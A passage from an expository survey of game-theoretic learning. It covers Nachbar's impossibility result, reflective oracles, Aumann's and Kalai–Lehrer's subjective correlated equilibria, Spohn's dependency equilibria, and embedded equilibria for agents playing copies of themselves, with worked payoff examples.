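which tends to 0. Each player gives zero probability to what really happens, namely that they meet at the first place forever. Neither absolute continuity nor a grain of truth holds, and yet they play a Nash equilibrium from the first round.

The belief is good enough because discounting makes errors about the distant future barely affect today's decision, so the players only have to forecast the near future. After 99 meetings each player is 99 per cent sure of the next one, although neither ever believes that the meetings will last forever. Absolute continuity is exactly what a player needs to forecast the whole infinite future accurately, but accurate forecasts of any fixed number of rounds ahead are enough for Nash-like play.

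Sandroni calls his weaker condition almost absolute continuity. It holds if one can replace the players' beliefs with others that give nearly the same short-run forecasts, satisfy absolute continuity, and leave the players' strategies nearly best responses. Here one can keep each player's belief until it is accurate enough and then substitute the truth. Under a further assumption about behaviour, Sandroni proves that this condition is both necessary and sufficient for play to become Nash-like. But an analyst can check the condition only by knowing how the players will act, so it does not explain why people who know little about each other would have suitable beliefs, which was Nachbar's question.

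Norman's reply addresses the evil twin more directly. Nachbar requires players to be able to predict any opponent in the set, including ones who harm themselves. If player 1 always goes to the first meeting place, the evil twin always goes to the second, and both get nothing. An optimising opponent who had learned to predict player 1 would not do this. Norman therefore requires players to learn only the courses of play that optimising players generate, and proves that this still leads to approximate Nash play.

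How much this helps depends on the game, as a comparison of three payoffs for player 1 shows. The first is his minmax payoff, the lowest average payoff to which an opponent can hold him when he responds optimally. The second is the best payoff he can guarantee with a fixed action against a hostile opponent. The third is the best payoff he can guarantee with a fixed action when the opponent plays her best response to it.

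| | Minmax payoff | Fixed action, hostile opponent | Fixed action, self-interested opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting game | 2/3 | 0 | 2 |
| Matching pennies | 0 | −1 | −1 |

Nachbar's result applies at every level of patience when the second number is below the first, as it is in both games. Norman's version of the impossibility requires the third number to be below the first, so it covers matching pennies but not the meeting game. In matching pennies, the twin who beats player 1 in every round also maximizes her own payoff, and Norman calls such an opponent an "evil genius".

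He gives a positive example for coordination games. Each player knows that the other's strategy depends on at most a certain number of past rounds and treats all such strategies as equally likely. If this limit is high enough, the set of such strategies includes nearly optimal ones that the players learn to predict. These randomise until the players coordinate, then repeat the successful choice. The players could fail to coordinate forever, but the probability of this is zero. The players must know the limit, since otherwise an opponent could always do something new.

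The reply does not cover matching pennies or rock–paper–scissors when players are not very patient. It also does not cover cases where, however patient the players are, every nearly optimal strategy in the set randomises among all actions after every history. Optimising opponents could then do anything, so predicting their behaviour is no easier than predicting everything.

### Strategies that can reason about themselves

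Leike and colleagues, who work in artificial intelligence, returned to the original condition and looked for a large set of strategies that contains its own best responses. The set of all strategies a computer program can carry out does not work, because two programs that each try to predict the other by running its code would simulate each other forever.

Their solution is a hypothetical device, a reflective oracle, that every program can consult. A program submits any program, including itself, and a number p, and the oracle answers whether the submitted program would output 1 with probability greater than p. The answer must be correct unless the probability is exactly p, in which case the oracle may answer at random.

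The exception prevents a paradox. Suppose a program asks the oracle whether the program itself is more likely to output 1 or 0, then outputs the less likely one. Any definite answer would be false. But if the oracle answers 1 or 0 with equal probability, the program outputs 1 exactly half the time, in which case a random answer is allowed. Similarly, a player in matching pennies can be unpredictable only by choosing heads or tails with equal probability.

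A player can hold a belief over the set of all strategies that programs with access to the oracle can carry out. It can then choose optimally by asking the oracle which of two actions has the higher expected value. This player is itself a program with access to the oracle, so its strategy is also in the set. The set therefore contains best responses to beliefs over it, and each player can give positive probability to the strategies the others are actually using.

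This does not contradict Nachbar's theorem, because the set does not meet all his conditions. He requires that for every randomised strategy in the set, the set also contain a deterministic strategy that only picks actions the randomised one plays with at least some minimum probability. Leike and colleagues note that deterministic best responses usually lie outside their set, even though it contains every deterministic computer program. When two actions are exactly equally good, the oracle chooses at random, and a program has no general way to detect the tie and break it.

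However, nobody can build a reflective oracle. A computer can only approximate one, with answers that eventually settle but no way to tell when they have. All the players must also consult the same oracle, which assumes some of the coordination that Nachbar wanted learning to explain. The construction proves that a large set with a grain of truth exists, which earlier impossibility results had made doubtful, but it does not show that real players would arrive at such beliefs.

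According to *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor, 2025), the 2016 paper did not fully settle Kalai and Lehrer's own problem. It concentrated on players who do not know the game and need a different method of choosing. The later paper proves that in known repeated games, Bayesian players with beliefs over this set converge to approximate Nash play. The result covers games such as matching pennies, where equilibrium requires randomising although nothing obliges a Bayesian player to randomise.

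The equivalence theorem assumes that players know their own payoffs, and its conclusion can fail when they don't. Leike and colleagues consider two players in matching pennies who see only their own rewards, 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and do not know what game they are in. Player 1 repeats heads, heads, tails, and player 2 always plays heads, so player 1 wins two rounds in three and player 2 wins one. Each is almost certain that departing from this routine would bring a reward of 0 forever, so neither departs, and what each sees agrees with their forecasts. Given the other's play, however, player 1 could win every round by always playing heads, and player 2 could win every round by repeating tails, tails, heads, so their play is not Nash play.

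Such players need a reason to experiment. Leike and colleagues use Thompson sampling, in which a player repeatedly draws one theory at random from their current beliefs and acts for a while as if it were true. The player therefore sometimes acts on an unlikely theory and sees what happens. If all players do this, the probability that each is playing a nearly best response tends to 1, even in an unknown game. Their strategies still need not be sensible off the path of play, because players who must learn the game from experience cannot learn about parts they never reach.

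## Two meanings of subjective correlated equilibrium

People's choices can be statistically linked even if they never communicate, when their information differs but has common causes, as it did for the two matching-pennies players who saw only their own rewards. Game theorists use the name "subjective correlated equilibrium" for two concepts that describe such situations. Robert Aumann's 1974 version lets players disagree about the probabilities, whether or not experience would support any of their beliefs. Kalai and Lehrer's 1995 version also requires each player's beliefs to match what that player observes.

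### A go-between with two cards

Aumann (1974), in *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies*, studied players who base their choices on events, such as horse races and elections, whose probabilities they may disagree about. The paper is best known for the idea of correlated strategies, but Forges and Ray (2024) point out in a retrospective that Aumann's main aim was to find out how such disagreements affect a game.

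The model adds a set of possible states of the world to an ordinary game. Each player i has a probability distribution Pᵢ over the states and receives a private signal that partly reveals the true state. A strategy assigns an action to each signal. The strategies form a subjective correlated equilibrium if, for every player i and every signal that i thinks possible, i's action has the highest expected payoff according to Pᵢ, given the other players' strategies.

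Suppose two players play matching pennies for a stake of 1, and player 1 again wants a match. Before they play, a go-between hands each player a sealed card marked H or T, and each plays the side on their card. Each secretly believes that the go-between favors them.

| Cards (player 1, player 2) | Winner | Player 1's probability | Player 2's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| H, H | player 1 | 3/8 | 1/8 |
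| T, T | player 1 | 3/8 | 1/8 |
| H, T | player 2 | 1/8 | 3/8 |
| T, H | player 2 | 1/8 | 3/8 |

If player 1's card is H, he thinks player 2 also has H with probability

(3/8) / (3/8 + 1/8) = 3/4.

Playing heads is then worth 3/4 − 1/4 = 1/2 to him, and playing tails is worth −1/2. These values swap when his card is T, so he follows the card either way. Player 2 thinks the cards differ three times in four, so she also follows hers and expects 1/2. Each player treats their card as evidence about the other's choice, but doesn't treat their own choice as a cause or a sign of it.

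Whatever one player wins, the other loses, yet both expect to come out ahead. If their beliefs were more extreme, and each were sure that the mediator was helping them, each would expect to win every time.

### What a common prior rules out

Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, returned to the model and added the assumption of a common prior, meaning that all players start from the same probabilities. Their probabilities may later differ, but only because they have received different signals. Economists also call this assumption the Harsanyi doctrine, after John Harsanyi, who called the case of differing priors "inconsistent".

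With a common prior, the two players in matching pennies cannot both expect to win, because their expected payoffs add up to zero under any single set of probabilities. To work out exactly which cards they would follow, let a, b, c and d be the shared probabilities of (H,H), (H,T), (T,H) and (T,T).

- Player 1 plays heads on H only if a ≥ b, and tails on T only if d ≥ c.
- Player 2 plays heads on H only if c ≥ a, and tails on T only if b ≥ d.

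Together these give a ≥ b ≥ d ≥ c ≥ a, so all four equal 1/4. The cards are then equivalent to two separate coin tosses, and the players follow the Nash equilibrium. Aumann notes that in every two-player zero-sum game, correlated equilibria with a common prior only combine strategies that are already optimal for each player.

In other games a go-between whom everybody trusts can help. Suppose two drivers meet at a narrow bridge, and each can wait or go.

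| | Driver 2 waits | Driver 2 goes |
|---|---|---|
| Driver 1 waits | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| Driver 1 goes | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

The payoffs are Aumann's. In the Nash equilibria, either one driver goes and the other waits, or both randomise and get 4⅔ on average. A go-between picks one of the three outcomes other than a crash, each with probability 1/3, and tells each driver only their own part. A driver told to go knows the other will wait, and gets 7 instead of 6 by obeying. A driver told to wait thinks the other is equally likely to wait or go, so waiting is worth (6 + 2)/2 = 4 and going is worth (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5. Both obey, and each gets 5 on average, which no mixture of the Nash equilibria can give to both.

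Aumann's main theorem in the 1987 paper treats the players' own choices as part of the state of the world, so it needs no go-between. Each player knows their own choice but may be unsure of the true state. If the players have a common prior and each maximises expected payoff in every state, their choices follow the distribution of a correlated equilibrium. The proof treats the state as the go-between's random draw and each player's choice as the recommendation. Nobody gains by departing from the recommendation, because each player is already choosing optimally given what they know. If the players have different priors, the same argument gives a subjective correlated equilibrium.

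So how widely the theorem applies depends on whether rational people should share a prior. Aumann defends the common prior by arguing that probabilities differ from tastes. People ask experts how likely something is and criticise others for wishful thinking, but it makes no sense to ask an expert what one ought to like. He thinks people who have always been "fed precisely the same information" have no rational basis for disagreeing. He also recalls the statistician Leonard Savage's point that, given enough observations, all reasonable priors lead to similar conclusions.

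Savage's point is a good reason to expect people to agree about things they observe often. It helps little with the two business partners who disagreed about the arbitrator, because neither had any observations to go on and neither belief was obviously less reasonable.

Still, dropping the common prior makes play harder to predict. The table shows player 1's payoffs in a zero-sum game from Aumann.

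| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Middle | −2 | 9 | −9 |
| Bottom | −2 | −9 | 9 |

Player 1's best strategy is top, which guarantees at least 1, and player 2's is left, which limits the loss to 1. Yet rational players may never use these strategies if their beliefs differ. Suppose a go-between recommends only middle or bottom to player 1 and only middle or right to player 2, and each player thinks they will win the 9 two times out of three. Following the recommendation is then worth 9 · 2/3 − 9 · 1/3 = 3 to each, while player 1 would expect only 2 from switching to top and player 2 only 2 from switching to left.

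Aumann reports that any two-player game without weakly dominated actions, not just this one, has subjective correlated equilibria in which both players' expected payoffs are arbitrarily close to the highest each could get. He concludes that the concept conveys little information and hides the conflict of interest that game theory is meant to analyse.

### A posteriori equilibrium and rationalizability

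The definition also has a loophole, which Brandenburger and Dekel illustrate with an example that can be retold as a horse race. Only player 1 will learn the winner before acting. He is certain that the favourite will win, while player 2 thinks the favourite and the outsider have equal chances.

| | Player 2 chooses L | Player 2 chooses R |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 chooses U | 3, 0 | 1, 2 |
| Player 1 chooses D | 0, 4 | 0, 1 |

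U is better for player 1 whatever player 2 does, but he plans to choose U if the favourite wins and D if the outsider wins. Player 2 therefore thinks U and D are equally likely, so she expects 2 from L and 1.5 from R. She chooses L, and he expects 3. Planning to choose D does not lower his expected payoff, because he gives the outsider zero probability of winning. The plan resembles player 2's threat in the L/R game.

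Aumann had already described a stricter concept, a posteriori equilibrium, that closes the loophole. It requires each player's action to be optimal after every signal, including signals that the player had thought impossible. Player 1 must then choose U whoever wins, so player 2 chooses R. With a common prior, the stricter requirement does not change the outcomes.

Brandenburger and Dekel proved in 1987 that a posteriori equilibrium is equivalent to a form of rationalizability. To define it, pick a set of actions for each player. These are best reply sets if every action in them is a best response to some probability distribution over the others' actions in the sets. An action is rationalizable if it belongs to some such collection. In matching pennies everything is rationalizable:

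1. Player 1 plays heads if he expects heads.
2. Player 2 plays heads if she expects tails.
3. Player 1 plays tails if he expects tails.
4. Player 2 plays tails if she expects heads.

Each expectation concerns an action that the other player could have a good reason to choose.

The theorem states that a list of payoffs, one for each player, can be the players' expected payoffs after they see their signals in an a posteriori equilibrium if and only if each payoff is what that player expects from a best response to a rationalizable belief.

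Every rationalizable action can be played in a subjective correlated equilibrium. If a mediator privately recommends a rationalizable action to each player, and each player then holds a belief about the others' recommendations that justifies the action, every player is willing to obey. The players' beliefs may conflict, because the definition does not require them to be consistent with one another.

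Conversely, every action that a player takes in some state of an a posteriori equilibrium is rationalizable. The action is optimal given the player's belief about the others after the signal that prompts it, and that belief gives weight only to actions that the others take in some state. The sets of actions that the players take across all states are therefore best reply sets, which contain only rationalizable actions.

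In matching pennies, a player who believes heads has probability x expects a payoff of |2x − 1| from the better side, which can be any number from 0 to 1. The hopeful players who expect a payoff of 1/2 are one case among infinitely many. Without a common prior or any record of what happened, a posteriori equilibrium requires little more than common knowledge that everyone is rational. That is enough to predict defection in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, but it rules out no outcome in matching pennies or in the table of the L/R game.

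With three or more players, the equivalence depends on allowing correlated beliefs, like those about the two sisters. Such beliefs can justify actions that no independent belief would. Brandenburger and Dekel prove a separate equivalence for players who must hold independent beliefs.

They also show when a subjective correlated equilibrium leads to Nash equilibrium. The players must agree in their beliefs about any third player, think that the others act independently, and hold beliefs that don't change with their own signals. In a two-player game the last condition is enough. The hopeful players in matching pennies violate it, since player 1 puts 3/4 on heads when his card is H and 1/4 when it is T. If he put 0.6 on heads whatever his card, he would always play heads. Player 2 would expect this and always play tails, so player 1 would have no reason to put 0.6 on heads. Under this condition,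 each player must therefore believe that the other plays heads with probability 1/2.

### Beliefs that match what each player sees

In a repeated game, players collect the evidence that Aumann's version leaves out. Kalai and Lehrer (1995), in *Subjective games and equilibria*, observe that Nash, Bayesian and correlated equilibrium all assume objective knowledge of the game and of the opponents' strategies, which people often lack. They replace this knowledge with each player's own assessment. The 1993 working paper *Subjective Games and Equilibria* grew out of an earlier one, "Bounded Learning Leads to Correlated Equilibrium".

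A belief here is a forecast of what the player will observe, including payoffs, after anything the player might do. It need not distinguish between the actions of opponents and the workings of chance. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, restate the definition as follows. Each player i receives a private message mᵢ before play begins. The strategies and beliefs form a subjective correlated equilibrium if, for each player i and every message that i can receive,

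1. i's strategy is a best response to i's forecasts given mᵢ, and
2. given mᵢ, i's forecasts assign the true probability to every sequence of things that i might observe when i follows that strategy.

The first condition resembles Aumann's. Aumann's version lacks the second, which restricts only forecasts about the course of action the player actually follows.

Nobody has to send the messages. When players see different things, their own histories do the job. Suppose the economy has been either strong or weak, with equal probability, and each of two shopkeepers has had a takings record that points to the true state with probability 3/4. Given the state, their records are independent. Both point to "strong" with probability

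½ · (¾ · ¾) + ½ · (¼ · ¼) = 5/16,

and one shopkeeper's record points to "strong" half the time. So a shopkeeper with a good record should think that the other also has one with probability 5/8. If each expands after a good record and cuts back after a bad one, they will do the same thing five times out of eight, although neither has talked to the other or tossed a shared coin. An analyst who looks at the game from that date on has to include this link.

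With perfect monitoring, all players have the same history, and their next choices are independent given that history. That is why Kalai and Lehrer's 1993 theorems did not need to allow for correlation.

The 1995 theorem covers players who see different things. Suppose each player best responds to a belief that contains a grain of truth about how that player's observations and payoffs depend on the player's own actions. Then for every ε > 0 there is a round T after which the players are in an ε-subjective correlated equilibrium of the remaining game, with their histories so far as the messages. Here ε means that, with probability above 1 − ε, the histories leave every player's forecasts within ε of the truth. This again happens because opinions merge with the truth, but each player's opinions now concern only what that player will see.

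### Wrong about one's own untried payoffs

With perfect monitoring and known payoffs, subjective equilibrium leads to the same play as some Nash equilibrium. Without these assumptions, it may not. Kalai and Lehrer's simplest application has only one player, who faces a multi-armed bandit, a row of slot machines with unknown payouts.

A gambler knows that machine A pays 0.5 every time. She has never tried machine B, and thinks that it pays 1 every time with probability q and otherwise never pays. One try would settle the matter. If B pays, she would stay with it, and if not, she would go back to A. Trying B therefore brings her, on average per round,

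q + (1 − q) · δ/2,

compared with 1/2 for staying with A. She tries B only if

q > (1 − δ)/(2 − δ).

With δ = 0.9 the threshold is 1/11. If her q is 1/20, she stays with A forever, even if B would pay every time. Her forecast of 0.5 in every round is correct, so this is a subjective equilibrium, but she wins only half of what she could. More patience lowers the threshold, to 1/101 with δ = 0.99, but a gambler whose q is low enough will still never try B.

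In a one-player game, a Nash equilibrium is the best choice given the true payoffs, so she would have to play B. The replacement argument that worked in the repeated prisoner's dilemma does not work here, because her false belief is about a machine, not an opponent's plan, and making it true would require changing the game. The business partners who disagreed about a coin of unknown bias were in the same position.

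In Kalai and Lehrer's Cournot example, firms choose how much to produce and the total determines the price. Suppose two firms have no costs and the true price is 12 − Q, where Q is their combined output. If they care only about the current season, each firm produces 4 in the Nash equilibrium, so the price is 4 and each earns a profit of 16.

Now suppose each firm correctly expects the other to produce 3 but believes that the price is 18 − 2Q. It expects a revenue of q(12 − 2q) from producing q, which is highest at q = 3. It forecasts a price of 6, and the true price is also 12 − 6 = 6, so neither firm sees evidence against its belief. Either could raise its profit from 18 to 20.25 by producing 4.5, but both think extra output would lower the price twice as much as it really would.

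Both firms earn more than in the Nash equilibrium because their shared mistake leads them to produce the cartel output. The opposite mistake lowers their profits. If both believe that the price is 7.2 − Q/2, each produces 4.8, the price is 2.4 as they forecast, and each earns only 11.52.

The Cournot example is less clear-cut than the gambler's, because patient firms could also produce 3 each in a Nash equilibrium by threatening to go back to 4 forever if either cheats, which works when δ is at least 9/17. A regulator who saw the high price could not tell from the output figures whether the firms were colluding or wrong about their customers. A firm that produced 3.1 for one season would forecast a price of 5.8 and get 5.9, so the mistake could persist only if firms rarely vary their output or if prices fluctuate enough to hide the difference. Fudenberg and Levine's objection to Hahn's conjectural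 equilibrium applies here too.

*Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) gives conditions under which players who have to learn their own payoffs end up near Nash play. Everyone sees all actions, but each player's payoffs are private, and each starts with a menu of possible average payoffs. Because actions are public, private histories cannot create the kind of link that the two shopkeepers had, so a player's private observations matter only for that player's beliefs about those averages. A grain of truth cannot be enough by itself, since the gambler has one, with q = 1/20. The theorem also requires the players' learning to satisfy a condition called asymptotic consistency. Under these conditions, play eventually stays close to that of an approximate Nash equilibrium of the remaining game.

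### Matching pennies with the results in view

If the two hopeful players met every day, they would not both stay hopeful for long. Each player learns from every win or loss what the other coin showed. Both expect to win three rounds in four, but only one of them can win each round, so at most one satisfies Kalai and Lehrer's second condition.

Suppose the go-between really deals the cards at random, and the coins match in 50 of the first 100 rounds. The odds of fair dealing against player 1's theory have then risen by a factor of

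(½)¹⁰⁰ / [(¾)⁵⁰ · (¼)⁵⁰] = (4/3)⁵⁰,

or about 1.8 million. If he had given fair dealing even one chance in a thousand at the start, he would now be nearly certain of it. Had he given it no chance at all, he would go on explaining away his losses, but his beliefs would still fail the second condition.

It makes no difference if one player is right about the go-between. If the cards really do match three times in four, Player 2 will notice that her card usually loses and start playing the opposite side. Player 1 will then find his own card misleading. The only stable probabilities are 1/4 each, the same as under a common prior.

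The same is true more generally. If players know their own payoffs, see each other's choices, and have correct forecasts after every signal, they all best respond to the true probabilities. These serve as a common prior, so the players' behavior is an ordinary correlated equilibrium. The subjective equilibrium in Aumann's 3-by-3 game also fails when forecasts must be correct, because no actual frequencies could give both players the payoff of at least 2 that they need to keep avoiding top and left.

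If the go-between kept the coins hidden and settled accounts only after the last game, both players could stay hopeful throughout. The second condition would then have no effect, so the two versions of subjective correlated equilibrium would allow the same beliefs.

Players can also reach correlated equilibrium without Bayesian beliefs. *Calibrated Learning and Correlated Equilibrium* assumes only that each player's forecasts are calibrated and that each player chooses the best response to the current forecast, ignoring future rounds. Calibrated means, for example, that in the rounds when a player forecasts heads with probability 3/4, heads comes up about three quarters of the time. Foster and Vohra prove that the long-run pattern of play must then approach the set of correlated equilibria, and that every correlated equilibrium is the limit under some calibrated learning rule. Depending on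 how each of them forecasts, two drivers who learn this way could end up with one of them always going first, or with the pattern that the go-between's three cards produced.

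## Beliefs that treat one's own choice as evidence about the other player

In Aumann's matching-pennies example, a player's card was evidence about the other player's coin, but the player's own choice was not. All the concepts so far likewise assume that a player who considers switching actions takes the others' simultaneous actions as given.

The assumption looks odd when the players are very similar. Suppose an AI agent knows it is playing a one-shot prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. This section uses the following payoffs.

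| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| C | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| D | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting gives a player a payoff 1 higher than cooperating, whatever the other player does, so joint defection is the only Nash equilibrium and the only correlated equilibrium. But an agent playing against a copy of itself will choose the same action as the copy, because both reason the same way. The agent can therefore expect 2 if it cooperates and 1 if it defects.

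Evidential decision theory recommends cooperating here, because learning that one had cooperated would be better news than learning that one had defected. Causal decision theory considers only the effects of each action, so it recommends defecting.

### Dependency equilibria

The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn built an equilibrium concept on conditional expectations of this kind in *Dependency Equilibria and the Causal Structure of Decision and Game Situation* (2003), and gave a shorter account in *Dependency Equilibria* (2007). Let p(a, b) be the probability that player 1 chooses a and player 2 chooses b. Then p is a dependency equilibrium if, for every action a that player 1 takes with positive probability and every alternative a′,

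Σ_b p(b | a) u₁(a, b) ≥ Σ_b p(b | a′) u₁(a′, b),

and the same holds for player 2. In a correlated equilibrium, the right-hand side would use p(b | a) as well, because a player who departs from a recommendation does not expect the other to depart too.

Suppose both players cooperate with probability 3/8, both defect with probability 3/8, and each of the two mixed outcomes has probability 1/8. Player 1 then thinks player 2 will cooperate with probability 3/4 if player 1 cooperates, and 1/4 if player 1 defects. Cooperating is worth 2 · 3/4 = 1.5, and defecting is worth 3 · 1/4 + 1 · 3/4 = 1.5. Neither action is better, so this is a dependency equilibrium. If a go-between dealt cards with the same probabilities, a player with card C would expect 1.5 from obeying and 3 · 3/4 + 1 · 1/4 = 2.5 from defecting, so he would defect.

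The example is one of a family of dependency equilibria that Spohn worked out. For any x from 0 to 1, both players cooperate with probability x(1 + x)/2, each outcome in which only one cooperates has probability x(1 − x)/2, and both defect with probability (1 − x)(2 − x)/2. The family runs from joint defection at x = 0 to joint cooperation at x = 1, and each player's expected payoff is 1 + x. According to *Totally mixed conditional independence equilibria of generic games* (2025), a game without special coincidences among its payoffs has isolated Nash equilibria but a high-dimensional set of dependency equilibria. Because dependency equilibrium allows so many outcomes, it can explain cooperation but does not predict it.

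Other philosophers had already defended cooperation with a "mirror principle", the principle that people in the same situation act in the same way. Spohn accepts their conclusion but finds the argument hasty, because joint defection also satisfies the principle and the principle is hard to apply when the players' situations differ.

### What defecting would reveal if nobody defects

When both players are certain to cooperate, the probability that the other cooperates given that I defect is undefined (0 divided by 0). Spohn solves this by taking the limit of the conditional probabilities along a sequence of distributions that approach the equilibrium and give every outcome positive probability.

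The limit depends on the sequence. Let b be the limiting probability that the other player cooperates if I defect. Defecting is then worth 3b + (1 − b) = 1 + 2b, so cooperation is optimal only if b is at most 1/2.

| How joint cooperation is approached | b | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Any defection is joint | 0 | 1 |
| Spohn's family, as x rises to 1 | 1/2 | 2 |
| Each player slips independently | 1 | 3 |

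All three sequences end in the same behaviour, so no amount of observed cooperation could distinguish them. The last sequence includes the usual assumption of game theory, which rules out cooperation.

Spohn's definition admits many outcomes because it requires only one suitable sequence. He proves that a pair of actions is a dependency equilibrium if it gives both players at least as much as some Nash equilibrium. The proof uses a sequence that puts a small, shrinking weight on the Nash equilibrium. A player who considers departing from the pair then takes the departure as evidence that the other player is following the Nash equilibrium, against which no action gives more than the Nash payoff.

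In *Dependency Equilibria*, Portakal and Windisch (2024) study a stricter definition, which requires all actions, including those nobody takes, to have equal conditional payoffs in the limit. This excludes some Nash equilibria. In the game "Bach or Stravinsky", two people want to go to a concert together. Meeting at Bach gives player 1 a payoff of 2 and player 2 a payoff of 1, meeting at Stravinsky reverses these payoffs, and missing each other gives both nothing. Meeting at Bach is a Nash equilibrium, but player 1 gets 2 there and could never expect more than 1 from Stravinsky, so no sequence of probabilities makes the two payoffs equal in the limit. Meeting at Stravinsky is excluded for the same reason, with the players' roles reversed. To include Nash equilibria, at least for generic games, Portakal and Windisch also allow sequences of numbers that are not probabilities. These sequences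 suit their algebra but are hard to interpret as anyone's beliefs.

### Players who also predict themselves

Spohn's dependency equilibrium is a distribution over one round of play, and its definition doesn't specify how players would come to believe in it. Meulemans and colleagues combine it with Kalai and Lehrer's subjective equilibrium to explain learning. Their players hold beliefs about "universes", each of which fully describes how everyone, including the player who holds the belief, behaves after every history.

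Suppose a player considers two universes equally likely. In the first, each player cooperates with probability 0.9, independently of the other, and in the second each defects with probability 0.9. If the player cooperates, the first universe becomes nine times as likely as the second, so the probability that the other cooperates is

0.9 · 0.9 + 0.1 · 0.1 = 0.82.

If the player defects, the probability that the other player cooperates is 0.18. Cooperating has an expected payoff of 1.64 and defecting 1.36. A player who ignored the evidence in their own action would put the probability at 0.5 either way, and would defect. Within each universe, neither choice affects the other. The choices are related only because the player does not know which universe is real.

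Let ρᵢ be player i's probabilities for whole courses of play, with i's own actions included, and let ρᵢ(a₋ᵢ | h, aᵢ) be the resulting forecast of the others' actions after history h if i now takes aᵢ. The strategies and beliefs form a subjective embedded equilibrium if, for every player i,

1. i's strategy is an embedded best response, meaning that it maximises i's expected discounted payoff when i works out the consequences of each action from ρᵢ(a₋ᵢ | h, aᵢ), and
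2. i's beliefs are uncontradicted, meaning that ρᵢ gives every course of play its true probability.

The second condition is Kalai and Lehrer's. The first differs from theirs in letting the forecast vary with aᵢ. For actions that i never takes, Meulemans and colleagues use limits as Spohn does, but they treat the choice of limit as part of the player's belief. Two players who always cooperate are in equilibrium if each believes that if they defected, the other would too, but not if each believes that the other would cooperate regardless.

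The convergence theorem covers repeated games in which every player sees all actions and knows their own payoffs. It requires a grain of truth, which now concerns the player's own strategy as well as the others', and a "grain of uncertainty", meaning that no finite history has probability zero. Then for every ε > 0 there is a round after which, with probability above 1 − ε, the players are in an ε-subjective embedded equilibrium of the remaining game. Their forecasts are within ε of the truth, and each strategy is an exact best response to those forecasts.

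The proof relies on the merging of opinions, as Kalai and Lehrer's did. Meulemans and colleagues also show, using a device much like the reflective oracle, that idealised players can have the required grain of truth.

### Two copies who do not know they are copies

Meulemans and colleagues illustrate the theorem with two identical agents who play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly and care only about the current round (δ = 0). Neither knows that the other is a copy. Each starts with a list of deterministic strategies and their probabilities. Each believes that the other player uses the same strategy as it does with probability α, and a strategy drawn separately from the list with probability 1 − α. Since the agents have the same beliefs and break ties in the same way, they in fact always act alike.

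Let m_k be the probability that a strategy drawn from the list defects in the first k rounds against an opponent who also defects. After k rounds of joint defection, an agent compares two explanations. If the other is a copy, one draw had to produce all those defections, which has probability m_k. If not, two separate draws had to, which has probability m_k². The probability that the other is a copy is therefore

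c = α / (α + (1 − α)m_k).

The agent's next action does not change c, because both explanations give that action the same probability. Against a copy, cooperating brings 2 instead of 1. Against a separate draw, defecting gains exactly 1, whether the other cooperates (3 instead of 2) or defects (1 instead of 0). Since the two gains are equal, the agent cooperates when c is greater than 1/2, which means

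α > m_k / (1 + m_k).

As k grows, m_k falls towards a limit m, the prior chance that a randomly drawn strategy keeps defecting for as long as its opponent does. If α exceeds m/(1 + m), the agents defect until m_k is low enough, then switch. With m = 0.2, the threshold is 0.2/1.2 = 1/6. The next table uses α = 0.25 and, for illustration, m_k = 0.2 + 0.8/2^k.

| History so far | Chance that one draw fits it | Probability of a copy | Next action |
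|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 0.25 | D |
| D | 0.6 | 0.36 | D |
| D, D | 0.4 | 0.45 | D |
| D, D, D | 0.3 | 0.53 | C |
| D, D, D, C | 0.05 | 0.87 | C |

Few strategies on the list defect three times and then cooperate, so when both agents do this in the same rounds, it becomes much more likely that the agents are copies of each other. The chance that one strategy drawn from the list fits the history cannot rise after that, and the agents cooperate forever.

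With α = 0.15, the agents never switch. One in five strategies on the list would defect forever anyway, so further defections eventually stop being evidence that the other player is a copy, and c levels off at about 0.47. Each agent then values cooperating at 0.94 and defecting at 1. They defect in every round, as both come to expect, and this too is a subjective embedded equilibrium. If either agent had cooperated, its copy would have cooperated too.

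The threshold depends on the payoffs. The derivation uses payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, for which defecting against a separate draw gains the same amount whatever that player does. With the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 from the earlier prisoner's dilemma, cooperating with a copy gains 2. After a long run of defections, a separate draw will almost certainly defect again, so defecting against it gains only about 1. The agents then need c to exceed 1/3, and the threshold for α falls to m/(2 + m), or 1/11 when m = 0.2.

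The outcome now depends on α, the agent's initial probability that the other player is a copy of itself. Meulemans and colleagues argue that α should be large, because a learner should favour simple explanations and a universe with two identical agents takes only about half as long to describe as one with two different agents of similar complexity. In this example, wrongly suspecting that the other player is a copy does little harm. If an agent with α = 0.25 meets a stranger who always defects, it cooperates once, in the fourth round, and gets 0 instead of 1. Because their actions differ in that round, the agent learns that the stranger is not a copy and defects from then on.

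### The causal objection

A causal decision theorist will object that an agent's cooperation may be evidence that its copy will cooperate, but does not cause the copy to do so. By defecting, the agent gets 3 instead of 2 if the copy cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the copy defects.

Spohn had the same worry. He had the idea 24 years before the 2007 paper but put it aside because he doubted that it made sense. He concedes that dependency equilibria "seem to be causal nonsense", since each choice appears to influence the other. He answers with Hans Reichenbach's principle that a correlation between two events may come from a common cause. A choice results from the player's beliefs and desires, and past events may have shaped both players' beliefs and desires together. In a later paper with the same title, Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus point to the two prisoners of the original story, whose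 long career of joint crimes gave them plenty of time to form linked expectations, which they need not give up when the police put them in separate cells.

Critics can reply that a causal model should treat a choice as an intervention, cut off from its past causes, so that it is evidence only about its effects. Spohn and colleagues answer that decision theory explains actions by the agent's beliefs and desires, so choices have causes that players can share. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023), which extends dependency equilibrium to players with private information, does not require a common cause, because the choices of two agents with similar decision procedures in similar situations can be logically connected without one.

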